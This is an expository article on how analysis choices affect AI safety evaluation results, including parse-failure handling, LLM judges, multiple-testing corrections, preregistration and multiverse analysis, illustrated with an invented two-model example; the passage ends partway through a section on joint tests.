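# Testing whether AI safety evaluation results survive other reasonable analysis choices

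## How a safety evaluation result depends on analysis choices

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system behaves in ways its evaluators consider unsafe. In the most common form, an evaluator sends a language model a fixed set of prompts, labels each response as harmful or safe, and summarizes the labels as a number. Developers, regulators and researchers use this number to support claims such as "model A is safer than model B".

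To get from a model's responses to a claim about safety, an evaluator makes many decisions, many of which a careful evaluator could have made differently. These include how to treat blank responses, who or what assigns the labels, whether to average over several test sets, and which statistical test to run. A *specification* is one complete set of the choices that lead from the data to a reported estimate. If a claim holds under one reasonable specification and fails under another, readers need to know that before they rely on it. Methods from psychology check for this by running every reasonable specification and showing all the results. Econometricians instead used algorithms that reduce a large statistical model to a small one, then check whether the small one can account for the results of competing models.

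Analysts have no settled convention to follow. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### From prompts to a claim

Suppose two language models, A and B, answer the same 400 prompts. (This invented example recurs throughout.) The scoring program marks 60 of A's responses (15.0%) and 40 of B's (10.0%) as harmful. The difference is 5.0 percentage points (pp), and the evaluator concludes that B is safer.

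An evaluator first chooses which prompts to use. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety datasets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them further, to as few as 40, without documenting how they chose which to keep. An evaluator might use the full set, a random subset, or a set without ambiguous items, such as a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt "to understand the warning signs better".

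The evaluator next chooses the settings under which the model responds: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the randomness of sampling, the length limit and the number of responses per prompt. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one small Llama model under several setups, each chosen in good faith. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of prompts with a system prompt and 47% without one. The evaluator also decides whether to test the model alone or in a *scaffold*, which is software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or makes further model calls before returning an answer.

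Human labels are expensive, so the scores usually come from an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels another model's responses. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's labels as ground truth or adjust them using rules of thumb. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models in *Safer or Luckier?*, they found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two sources by up to 98%. An evaluator could reasonably use another judge, a panel of judges or a human check on a sample. The evaluator could also replace the single safe-or-unsafe verdict, which *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes as typical, with separate scores on several criteria.

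A *parse failure* is a response or verdict from which the scoring program cannot extract an answer, for example because the model returned fragments or the judge wrote at length without choosing a label. The evaluator can count such cases as harmful, count them as safe, drop them, or run them again. A real pipeline can combine several of these rules. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, and collected 62,808 records. The study excluded 625 empty responses, coded garbled but non-empty multiple-choice answers as incorrect, and re-scored 996 cases in which the judge had failed. It also dropped 2,066 records produced with the wrong model or the wrong prompt and 5 that re-scoring could not fix, which left 60,112 records.

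Pooling results by averaging over models or benchmarks gives a steadier number but can hide large differences between them. In Gringras's data, a scaffold called map-reduce, which breaks a question into sub-questions, barely changed the pooled score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 percentage points worse with it, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 percentage points better.

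### The statistical test

A difference of 5.0 pp might be luck. If the two models were equally safe, one would still do somewhat better on any particular 400 prompts. The usual check divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two models' harmful rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of responses, and p is the harmful rate for both models together, 12.5%. The standard error is 2.34 percentage points, and z is about 2.14.

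The *p-value*, calculated from z, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if A and B do not truly differ. For z = 2.14 it is about 0.03. People often misread it as the probability that the two models are equally safe. An evaluator who sets a *significance level* of 0.05 calls any result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. A *false positive* is a significant result when no true difference exists, and the *false-positive rate* is how often a procedure produces one. The rate should be 5% for a single test fixed in advance with a significance level of 0.05.

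A *confidence interval* gives a range of values instead of a verdict. The method for computing 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated uses. The interval for the gap between A and B is 0.4 to 9.6 pp, so the data are compatible with both a trivial gap and a large one. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers misinterpret intervals less often than p-values, although many still overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

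Twelve of A's 60 harmful scores and 4 of B's 40 are parse failures that the program counted as harmful. Another evaluator might drop them, arguing that an unreadable response harms nobody.

| Treatment of parse failures | A | B | Difference | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as harmful | 60 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 5.0 pp | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| Dropped | 48 of 388 | 36 of 396 | 3.3 pp | 1.48 | 0.14 |
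| Counted as safe | 48 of 400 | 36 of 400 | 3.0 pp | 1.38 | 0.17 |

Whether the result is significant depends on 16 of the 800 responses. The estimate changes less. B looks better in every row, and the interval after dropping the failures, about −1.0 to 7.6 percentage points, overlaps heavily with the first interval.

The evaluator can also choose a different statistical test. Both models answered the same prompts, which the formula above ignores. A paired test compares the models prompt by prompt and uses only the prompts on which they differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for comparing models. If A alone fails on b prompts and B alone on c, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c). With the parse failures counted as harmful, b − c is 20 however many prompts both models fail, but b + c can be anywhere from 20 to 100. So z is between 2.0, if the models never fail on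 the same prompt, and 4.5, if B fails only where A also fails. Pairing could support the claim even after the parse failures are dropped. If the other model's responses to those prompts were all safe, z would be between 1.3 and 3.5. The evaluator needs the prompt-level records to calculate z, because the totals give only these ranges.

Gringras found the same kind of sensitivity in real data. A scaffold called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, lowered pooled safety by 0.8 pp (p = 0.017). The drop was 0.4 pp (p = 0.109) without Gemini 3 Pro in the pool and 0.5 pp (p = 0.159) without Opus 4.6, neither of which is statistically significant. The full-sample drop is significantly different from zero but is within the ±2 pp margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter, so "ReAct reduces safety" and "ReAct makes no practical difference" are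 both defensible descriptions of the result.

### Re-analysis, re-measurement and changes of question

Everything in the table above is *re-analysis*, which applies new choices to stored responses and scores. Swapping the judge, rewording the prompts or raising the length limit is *re-measurement*, which collects new responses or new scores. Re-analysis requires few resources, and anyone with the records can do it. But it cannot reveal an error that affects all the stored scores. If the judge labels A's responses harmful because they are blunt, every specification that uses its labels will contain that error.

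Ordinary standard errors account for which prompts happened to be in the set, but they too leave out the fact that another judge or another wording might have given different scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that these standard errors are 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them a safety benchmark. Adding prompts does not fix this, because the variation between judges does not shrink as the prompt set grows. Scores also vary between runs. *evalci* (2026) notes that, with random sampling, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

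Sometimes two specifications disagree because they estimate different quantities. Their results then don't contradict each other, and the disagreement doesn't show that either is fragile. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs wider intervals because the benchmark is only a sample from that universe, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

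It can be hard to separate technical analysis choices from those that change what is being measured. Dropping parse failures is a choice about how to handle stored data, but it also changes the quantity under study from harm per prompt sent to harm per readable response. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients abandon treatment during a trial, so they report both an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone, and a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only those who followed the plan. Gringras applied both analyses to safety evaluations. For Gemini 3 Pro on multiple-choice items, parse failures rose from 1.0% to 3.4% under the ReAct scaffold, and the scaffold's effect on safety was −1.6 percentage points by intention-to-treat and +0.6 by per-protocol. The intention-to-treat figure is probably the one that matters to a developer whose product breaks on garbled output.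 Someone studying the model's dispositions may prefer the per-protocol figure, provided the garbling is unrelated to the content of the prompts, which is worth checking.

### The garden of forking paths

Such flexibility can harm the results of evaluators who try many analyses and publish the best one, a practice known as p-hacking. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a single analysis can also mislead if the analyst chose it after seeing the data.

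An analyst computes a test statistic T(y; φ) from the data y and the analysis choices φ. The 5% error rate holds when the analyst fixes φ beforehand, because the analyst would have run the same test on any data that chance might have produced. It clearly fails when the analyst tries many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a case in between, T(y; φ(y)), where the analyst runs one test but would have run another if the data had come out differently. The p-value describes what would happen across all the datasets that could have occurred, so the calculation has to include the analyses the analyst would have run on those datasets.

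The evaluator of A and B, for example, might see 12 unreadable responses from A, reason that a model that answers a dangerous request with fragments has not refused it, and count them as harmful. If most of the unreadable responses had come from B, counting them as harmful would have shrunk the gap, and the same evaluator might have reasoned that a formatting glitch is not a harm and excluded them. Both arguments are reasonable, and either way the evaluator runs only one test and doesn't feel they have searched for a result. But choosing the rule this way favours finding a difference, so the evaluator will report a difference between two equally safe models more than 5% of the time. How much more often depends on how many alternative analyses were available and how closely their results are correlated.

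Gelman and Loken took their cases from psychology. Two papers published in the same journal in the same year linked women's menstrual cycles to their behaviour, one to wearing red or pink and the other to voting. The clothing study compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days, while the voting study compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Both found significant results, and both teams could cite earlier literature for their choice of days, but neither had registered its analysis rules in advance.

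Gelman and Loken argued that an analyst may explore the data freely but can then no longer offer the p-value as protection against chance. They sympathized with the objection that science should follow the data, so different results should lead to a different paper. They also noted that having many possible analyses does little damage where true differences are large and measurement is precise. If A had produced 160 harmful responses to B's 40, no treatment of 16 parse failures would matter. Their argument was about psychology, but it also applies to a gap of 5 pp on 400 prompts if the evaluator settled the scoring rules with the scores in view.

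### What preregistration fixes

The standard remedy is *preregistration*. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes it as specifying the design and analysis plan in advance, posting the plan in a public repository before observing the outcomes, and reporting all the planned analyses. This fixes the analysis choices φ before the data y exist, which restores the ordinary meaning of the p-value. Clinical trials have long worked this way. Gringras, whose own study is an exception, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

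A plan limits analysis choices only where it is specific. Bakker and colleagues scored 105 plans on 29 choices open to researchers. Among free-format plans, 81% did not mention missing data and 45% did not mention exclusion criteria. Among plans written on a structured form with 26 questions, the shares were 29% and 15%, though only 6% fully specified the treatment of missing data. Researchers had picked their own format, so the more careful ones may have chosen the longer form. A and B differ in how they handle missing data and exclusions. A plan to "compare harmful-response rates at the 0.05 level" would have permitted every row of the table.

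Preregistration relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone can query a released language model, look at the result and register the "plan" afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the first eligible model released later. Researchers using their template must state what counts as an invalid output, whether they will rerun, drop or fill in such cases, and what rate of invalid outputs would lead them to abandon the model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tried 11 configurations on 20 models, in two tasks where the true effect was zero: spotting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and comparing calories in food diaries. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first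 task and 72.7% for the second.

Neither task concerned safety, and the idea only partly applies to safety evaluations. A claim about models A and B cannot be tested on a later model C. However, the judge can be a future model, since it is only the measuring instrument. Prompts written after the plan is made public would serve a similar purpose.

A preregistered plan can still be flawed. Gringras discovered after registration that the items meant to measure sycophancy instead tested factual knowledge about AI, and had to add a new benchmark by addendum. The study also replaced its registered statistical model, and a configuration error limited the scaffolded runs to half the planned output length. The public log of deviations lets readers judge these changes, but registration did not prevent them. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues more generally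 that blocking selective reporting does not guarantee a correct test of the prediction. Some methodologists also reject the idea that valid inference needs preregistration, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* does.

Gelman and Loken had reservations about preregistration. Much of their applied work used public data they already knew well, and their most important hypotheses came from looking at it. For such cases they recommended analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of singling one out. That advice suits stored evaluation data, and following it also shows how much a result depends on the analysis choice, which preregistration does not. If the evaluator of A and B had registered the rule that unreadable responses count as harmful, the p-value of 0.03 would carry its textbook meaning, but dropping those 16 responses would still give 0.14.

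## How the number of specifications changes the false-positive rate

An evaluator who runs enough specifications on two equally safe models will probably find one in which the models appear to differ. The probability depends on the number of specifications, how strongly their results are correlated, and how the evaluator uses them.

### The chance of at least one false positive

If no true difference exists, a single test at significance level α correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − α. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability (1 − α)², and k independent tests with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

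1 − (1 − α)^k

Statisticians call this the *family-wise error rate*. It rises quickly when α is 0.05:

| Independent tests (k) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 64 | 96% |

A few decisions can produce this many specifications because the options multiply. Three rules for parse failures, three prompt sets and two statistical tests make 18 specifications, and six yes-or-no decisions make 64.

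But specifications run on the same data are not independent tests. In the example of models A and B, the three treatments of parse failures agree on 784 of the 800 responses. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful responses and equally likely to give unreadable ones, the z statistic from counting failures as harmful would have a correlation of about 0.91 with the one from counting them as safe. Dropping the failures is almost the same test as counting them as safe (correlation 0.999). With correlations this high, the chance of at least one false positive among the three tests is about 7%, half of what the formula gives for three independent tests.

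Šidák (1967) proved in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions* that correlation can only help in this situation. For jointly normal variables X₁ to X_k with mean zero and any correlations at all,

P(|X₁| ≤ c₁, …, |X_k| ≤ c_k) ≥ P(|X₁| ≤ c₁) × … × P(|X_k| ≤ c_k)

If the X's are test statistics and the c's are their critical values, the left side is the probability that no test is significant, and the right side is what that probability would be if the tests were independent. So 1 − (1 − α)^k is an upper bound on the family-wise error rate. The lower bound is α, because adding tests cannot remove a false positive from the first one. The rate equals α when all the tests are identical.

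Šidák's inequality covers two-sided tests whose statistics are jointly normal, which is roughly true of harmful rates on several hundred prompts. With one-sided tests, the false-positive rate can exceed the bound. An evaluator who tests "A is worse" at 5% and "B is worse" at 5% has a 10% chance of a false positive, not the 9.75% given by the formula, because the two errors never happen together. The looser bound kα holds for any tests, however they depend on each other.

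The number of specifications is a poor guide to the false-positive rate unless we also know how different they are. Suppose the evaluator of models A and B fits a linear regression that predicts harm from which model answered, with six optional controls such as the prompt's length and topic. Including or omitting each control gives 64 regressions. Because both models answered the same prompts, every control is perfectly balanced between them, and the estimated gap is 5.0 percentage points in all 64. Only the standard errors differ, so the false-positive rate for the whole set stays near the 5% of a single test rather than the 96% of 64 independent tests.

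### What a few flexible choices do in practice

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The basic experiment drew two groups of 20 observations at random from the same normal distribution. Simmons and colleagues gave an imaginary researcher up to four kinds of flexibility, and counted how many of 15,000 simulated samples produced a significant result in at least one of the available analyses.

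| Flexibility | False-positive rate at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| (a) Two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5: test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Test, then add 10 observations per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| (c) Control for gender, or test whether gender changes the effect | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
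| (a) and (b) | 14.4% |
| (a), (b) and (c) | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of the four choices looks minor alone, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. Combining their options gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses. If these were independent, the false-positive rate would be 97.5%. Because they are correlated, the simulated rate was 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would produce. A stricter significance level of 0.01 lowered the combined rate only to 21.5%.

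Simmons and colleagues also ran the procedure on real students. They reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made participants nearly a year and a half younger than listening to a control song (p = 0.040). The analysis adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. The short version of the report also left out a third song, a long list of other questions, and the researchers' checks of the results after roughly every ten participants.

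Collecting more data when a result is not significant is easy in AI evaluation, where another batch of prompts may cost very little. In one simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per group, tested after every added observation, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. Safety evaluations usually have far larger samples, but these offer little protection because the 5% error rate of a single test does not depend on sample size. Larger samples only make the spurious differences smaller.

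In *Large Language Model Hacking*, a study closer to safety scoring, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 social-science tasks, including hate speech and misinformation, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. Among the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, 94.4% came out significant with at least one combination of model and prompt. With only the seven best models, 69.7% did.

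Searching across combinations can also hide a difference. Where the human labels showed one, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, or 68.1% with the seven best models. A developer who wants to report that a new model is no less safe than the old one has an incentive to search for such a combination, and a family-wise error rate does not measure these misses.

The number of combinations explains only part of the 94.4%. A single combination chosen at random gave a false positive in 26% to 33% of cases for most models, because labelling errors can differ systematically between the groups being compared. Baumann and colleagues also counted a hypothesis as null whenever the human labels showed no significant difference, so some of their "false" positives were probably real differences that the human labels missed. Of these two problems, systematic labelling error matters more for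 safety evaluations. The formula 1 − (1 − α)^k is an upper bound only if each test has an error rate of α, and a biased judge raises that rate above α even when the evaluator tries only one specification.

An LLM judge's scores can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests on uncorrected judge scores. For ratings on a five-point scale and most measures of agreement, the false-positive risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, better agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it. Adjusting for the number of specifications does not correct this error. Arawjo instead uses a random sample of human labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

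### Reporting the best result, requiring all of them, or counting

So far the evaluator has been free to report whichever specification gave a significant result. This freedom pushes the false-positive rate above α and towards the upper bound.

An evaluator could instead claim a difference only if it is significant in every specification. The false-positive rate then cannot exceed α, regardless of how many specifications there are or how they correlate. All of them can be significant only if the first one is, and when there is no real difference, that happens only 5% of the time at α = 0.05. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that false positives became harder to manufacture when a result had to hold across several configurations.

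Requiring every specification to detect a difference reduces *power*, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. Correlation between the tests raises this figure towards 80%, but the requirement can never have more power than its weakest specification. If the true harmful rates of A and B were 15% and 10%, an unpaired test on all 400 prompts would detect the gap about 57% of the time, and a test on a subset of 40 prompts about 10% of the time. Anyone who hopes to find no difference can therefore add one defensible specification with low power, which will probably miss the difference. The list of specifications needs as much scrutiny under this rule as it does when an evaluator reports the best one.

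For models A and B, only one of the three ways of handling parse failures gives a significant result, so the claim fails this requirement. This failure is not evidence that the two models are equally safe.

A common compromise is to count the significant specifications. Suppose 10 of 64 are significant. If A and B do not differ, an average of 5% of the specifications, or 3.2, will be significant, however correlated they are. But the correlations affect how much the count varies around that average. If the 64 tests were independent, 10 or more would be significant by chance about 0.1% of the time. If they were nearly identical, the count would be close to 0 in 95% of datasets and close to 64 in the other 5%. The strength of the evidence from a given count therefore depends on how correlated the specifications are, which cannot be determined from the count alone.

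Near-duplicates distort a count as well. Dropping the failures and counting them as safe are practically one test, so finding no significant difference between A and B under two of the three treatments is weaker evidence than a majority suggests. Without knowing the correlations between specifications, an evaluator can say only that, if there is no real difference, the chance of half or more being significant is at most 2α, or 10%, since the average share is 5%. A more precise statement requires a joint test, which compares the whole set of results with what chance would produce in the same data.

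### Candidate variables and candidate models

Econometricians met a version of this problem when choosing which variables to include in a regression. Each of n candidate variables can be in or out, so there are 2^n possible models. *We Ran One Regression* (Hendry and Krolzig, 2004), part of a dispute over what explains differences in economic growth between countries, discusses two datasets. One has 41 candidate variables, which allows about 2.2 trillion models, and the other has 62, which allows about 4.6 × 10^18. If every model counted as an independent test, false positives would be almost certain.

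Hendry and Krolzig argued for counting candidate variables rather than models. Suppose an investigator starts from one regression with all n candidates and keeps each variable whose t statistic (its coefficient divided by its standard error) is significant at level α. Each irrelevant variable has probability α of being kept, so if all n are irrelevant, the investigator keeps αn of them on average. At α = 0.025, that is about 1 variable out of 41, or 1.5 out of 62.

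Trying all 2^n models does not change that average if the candidate variables are uncorrelated with one another. Removing one variable then leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so with 41 candidates, the trillions of regressions contain only 41 distinct t-tests, apart from small changes in the standard errors. The regressions with balanced controls for A and B behaved the same way.

An average of one or two false finds still leaves a high chance of at least one. The probability of keeping none of 62 irrelevant variables is

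(1 − 0.025)^62 ≈ 0.21

so the investigator will keep at least one about 79% of the time. The probability of keeping exactly one is 0.33, exactly two 0.26, and exactly three 0.13. This is the earlier formula again, with n variables in place of k tests. A single variable that survives from a list of 62 is therefore weak evidence of anything. Seventeen survivors out of 41, which is roughly what some of the growth studies found, are far more than chance selection could explain.

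An investigator who wants the chance of any false find to be α can set a stricter level δ for each test. Solving 1 − (1 − δ)^n = α gives

δ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

For n = 10 and α = 0.05, the threshold δ is 0.0051. Hendry and Krolzig (2002) tested this rule in *The Properties of Automatic Gets Modelling* by drawing sets of up to 40 independent t statistics 100,000 times, and the largest statistic in each set behaved as the rule predicts. But a threshold this strict discards relevant variables with moderate effects. In one preliminary check of their own search software, they used twice the strict level.

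An information criterion, which scores a model by its fit minus a penalty for each variable, also doesn't avoid the problem, because it implicitly sets a significance level. Hendry and Krolzig calculated this level for BIC, a popular criterion, with 140 observations and 40 irrelevant candidate variables. Their two approximations imply that BIC would keep at least one irrelevant variable between 70% and 91% of the time.

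The argument that the number of models does not matter assumes that the starting regression contains the process that generated the data as a special case, so no relevant variable can be missing. It also assumes that the regression's errors are independent, normal and unrelated to the candidate variables. Hendry and Krolzig themselves found this hard to believe of the growth data. The candidates should also be uncorrelated. Otherwise a variable's t statistic depends on which others are present, and software has to try many deletion orders to find which variables matter.

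Another condition is that the investigator uses the same threshold to decide whether to keep each variable. Someone who picks a favourite model does not do this. Suppose an economist wants one particular variable to matter. It appears in half of the 2^n models, and its t statistic varies among them if the candidates are correlated. Choosing the model where it looks strongest then raises the false-positive rate for that variable above α. Even if the candidates are uncorrelated, an economist willing to report whichever of the 62 variables came out strongest has a 79% chance of finding a significant one when none of them matters.

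Hendry and Krolzig apply the αn count even to investigators who sift through every model for one that suits their beliefs, which seems too generous. The count describes what a t-test rule keeps by chance, and an investigator who chooses a model for its conclusion no longer follows that rule. Hendry and Krolzig distinguish looking for support without seriously harming the model from hiding the evidence against it, and their main safeguard is to use *encompassing* tests to expose the hiding. A model encompasses a rival if it can account for the rival's findings, and a model chosen by ignoring awkward evidence will tend to fail such a test.

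How far Hendry and Krolzig's argument applies to safety evaluations depends on the analysis choice. The topic, length and language of a prompt can all enter one regression together. An evaluator who tests 41 prompt features for a link with harmful responses, at the 2.5% level, should expect about one false link, and fitting more regressions with the same features won't necessarily add to it. Rules for parse failures and choices of judge, however, change the outcome variable itself, and no single regression contains all of them as special cases. For those choices, the false-positive rate depends on the number of specifications and the correlations between them. Hendry and Krolzig were writing about economic data, so applying their argument to prompt features is an extrapolation.

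### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, compares each p-value with α/k instead of α. The bound kα implies that k tests at level α/k have a combined error rate of at most α, whatever their dependence. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply each p-value by k and compare the result with α. For A and B, the smallest of the three p-values is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The corrected p-value is about 0.10, so the difference is no longer significant. Using δ from the formula above gives a threshold of 0.01695, which is only slightly looser.

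Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but all three are significant under Holm's method, whose thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method doesn't change the result for A and B, because their smallest p-value fails at the first step.

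Evaluations that rank several models need correction for multiple comparisons even with a single specification. Comparing K models involves K(K − 1)/2 pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), or 36 for nine models. *evalci* applies Holm's method to nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. It discusses only the eight pairs of adjacent models in the ranking but corrects for all 36, since a ranking implies every comparison. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after correction, including one of 1.3 points. Testing each pair under 18 specifications would bring the total to 648 tests.

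Bonferroni's and Holm's methods guard against any possible dependence, so they are needlessly strict when the tests largely repeat each other. A better approach is to estimate how large the best result would be by chance, given how the actual tests correlate. White (2000) did this in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* for forecasting models. The procedure compares the best of many models with a benchmark:

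1. For each model k, calculate f̄_k, its average advantage over the benchmark across n observations. Record the best result, V = max √n f̄_k.
2. Draw a new sample of n observations from the data, with replacement, and recalculate every model's average advantage as f̄*_k. (Data ordered in time require drawing blocks of neighbouring observations.)
3. Record V* = max √n (f̄*_k − f̄_k). Subtracting the observed advantage makes V* show what chance alone produces when no model beats the benchmark.
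4. Repeat this several hundred times. The corrected p-value is the share of V* values at least as large as V.

Recalculating every model on the same new sample preserves the correlation between models, so the maximum accounts for it automatically.

White tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1991 to 1994. Choosing three predictors from 29 gave 3,654 models. The best one predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as though it were the only model, and 0.2040 after correcting for the search. Bonferroni's correction would have given the maximum value of 1, since 3,654 times 0.0036 is about 13. Going by White's two p-values, searching the 3,654 models raised the chance of a false positive about as much as running 63 independent tests. The corrected p-value rose only gradually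 as White added models, with flat stretches where the added models resembled ones already tried.

The same method can be applied to a set of specifications by replacing the "advantage over the benchmark" used in forecasting with each specification's z statistic. White describes a variant that draws the statistics from a joint normal distribution with the estimated correlations. For A and B, with two-sided tests, the largest of the three z statistics would reach 2.14 by chance in about 4.6% of draws. The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.046, less than half of Bonferroni's 0.10 and just low enough to be significant. If the evaluator instead shuffles the 800 scored responses between the two models at random, the p-value is about 0.051. The two values differ because counts of harmful responses can change only by whole numbers. Both calculations are reasonable, and there is no good reason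 to treat 0.046 and 0.051 as different findings.

Even the lower figure is evidence only that the models differ on at least one of the three measures, which is a narrower claim than "B is safer". The difference comes from the measure that counts unreadable responses as harmful. Most of the unreadable responses came from A, so the difference could be largely that A produces more garbled output.

Arawjo used simulations to compare many corrections for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Romano and Wolf's method, which applies the maximum-statistic idea step by step as Holm does with p-values, was among those that did well. Arawjo recommends it only for evaluations with at least 30 items, because resampling becomes unstable below that. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's method, a refinement of Holm's for pairwise comparisons. A grid of eight models and five prompts produces 780 pairwise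 comparisons on the same items, which makes simple corrections far too cautious.

Simmons and colleagues considered correcting α for flexible analysis but rejected the idea. They argued that nobody can say how many choices contributed to a typical published result, and that without a fixed rule for the adjustment, the correction adds another flexible choice. They preferred to make researchers disclose their choices. An evaluator who lists every specification beforehand largely answers the first objection, provided the list includes the ones tried and abandoned. The second objection has some force, as the two corrected p-values for A and B show, and the evaluator can answer it only by choosing the correction beforehand too. A single specification named in advance as the main analysis needs no correction, even if the evaluator also publishes the other 17.

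## Running every reasonable specification

Psychologists have developed two related methods for showing how much a result depends on analysis choices. *Multiverse analysis* runs every combination of the reasonable choices and reports all the results. A *specification curve* shows the estimates from all reasonable specifications, sorted by size, with the choices behind each. Both methods reanalyze existing data, so an evaluator can apply them to existing safety scores.

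### Listing and combining the choices

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis with a fresh look at the voting study that Gelman and Loken had discussed. That study surveyed 275 women and then another 502. It reported that fertility affected religiosity in opposite ways in single women and women in relationships, and found the same pattern for voting in the second survey. Steegen et al. went through four steps for the first survey:

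1. List every choice and its reasonable options. There were five ways to decide which days count as fertile, two ways to estimate when the next period starts, three ways to decide who counts as single, three rules about irregular cycles, and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, the options came from other papers by the same research group.
2. Combine the options, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications.
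3. Drop the inconsistent combinations. For example, an analysis that excludes women by the cycle length they reported should not then use a different, computed cycle length to estimate their next period. This left 120.
4. Run the same test on all 120 datasets and show every p-value.

The original study reported p = 0.012 for religiosity in the first survey, but only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant result. In the second survey, which allowed 210 specifications, 42% gave a significant result for religiosity, 46% for voting and 57% for campaign donations.

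A grid of the p-values showed which choices mattered. An important one was how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". Most of the religiosity results in the second survey lost significance if these women counted as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut one set of specifications from 120 to 40 and the other from 210 to 70. Steegen et al. call such improvements "deflating" the multiverse. An evaluator could do the same by fixing the output format that causes most parse failures.

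Steegen et al. did not offer a formal test or set a threshold for calling a result robust. A share such as 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how correlated the specifications are.

### Drawing the curve

The researchers who had simulated false positives in psychology also developed the specification curve. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory being tested, is likely to be statistically valid, and does not duplicate another in the set. Two specifications that differ only in using the logarithm of x + 1 or of x + 1.1 are duplicates, so an analyst should include only one. If the full set is too large to run, the analyst can run a random sample of a few thousand.

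They applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, including which storms to leave out as outliers and how to measure a name's femininity, produced 1,728 specifications. The upper part of their plot shows the estimates in order of size, and marks below each one show the choices that produced it. The estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths. Almost all (1,704) were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

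Critics had already published four letters about the hurricane study, proposing other specifications in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues found nearly 1,700 such specifications, and 37 that supported the original finding.

### Testing all the specifications jointly

A joint test asks how surprising the whole curve would be if the effect were zero in every specification. No simple formula answers this, because the specifications reuse the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore generate curves for which the null hypothesis is true:

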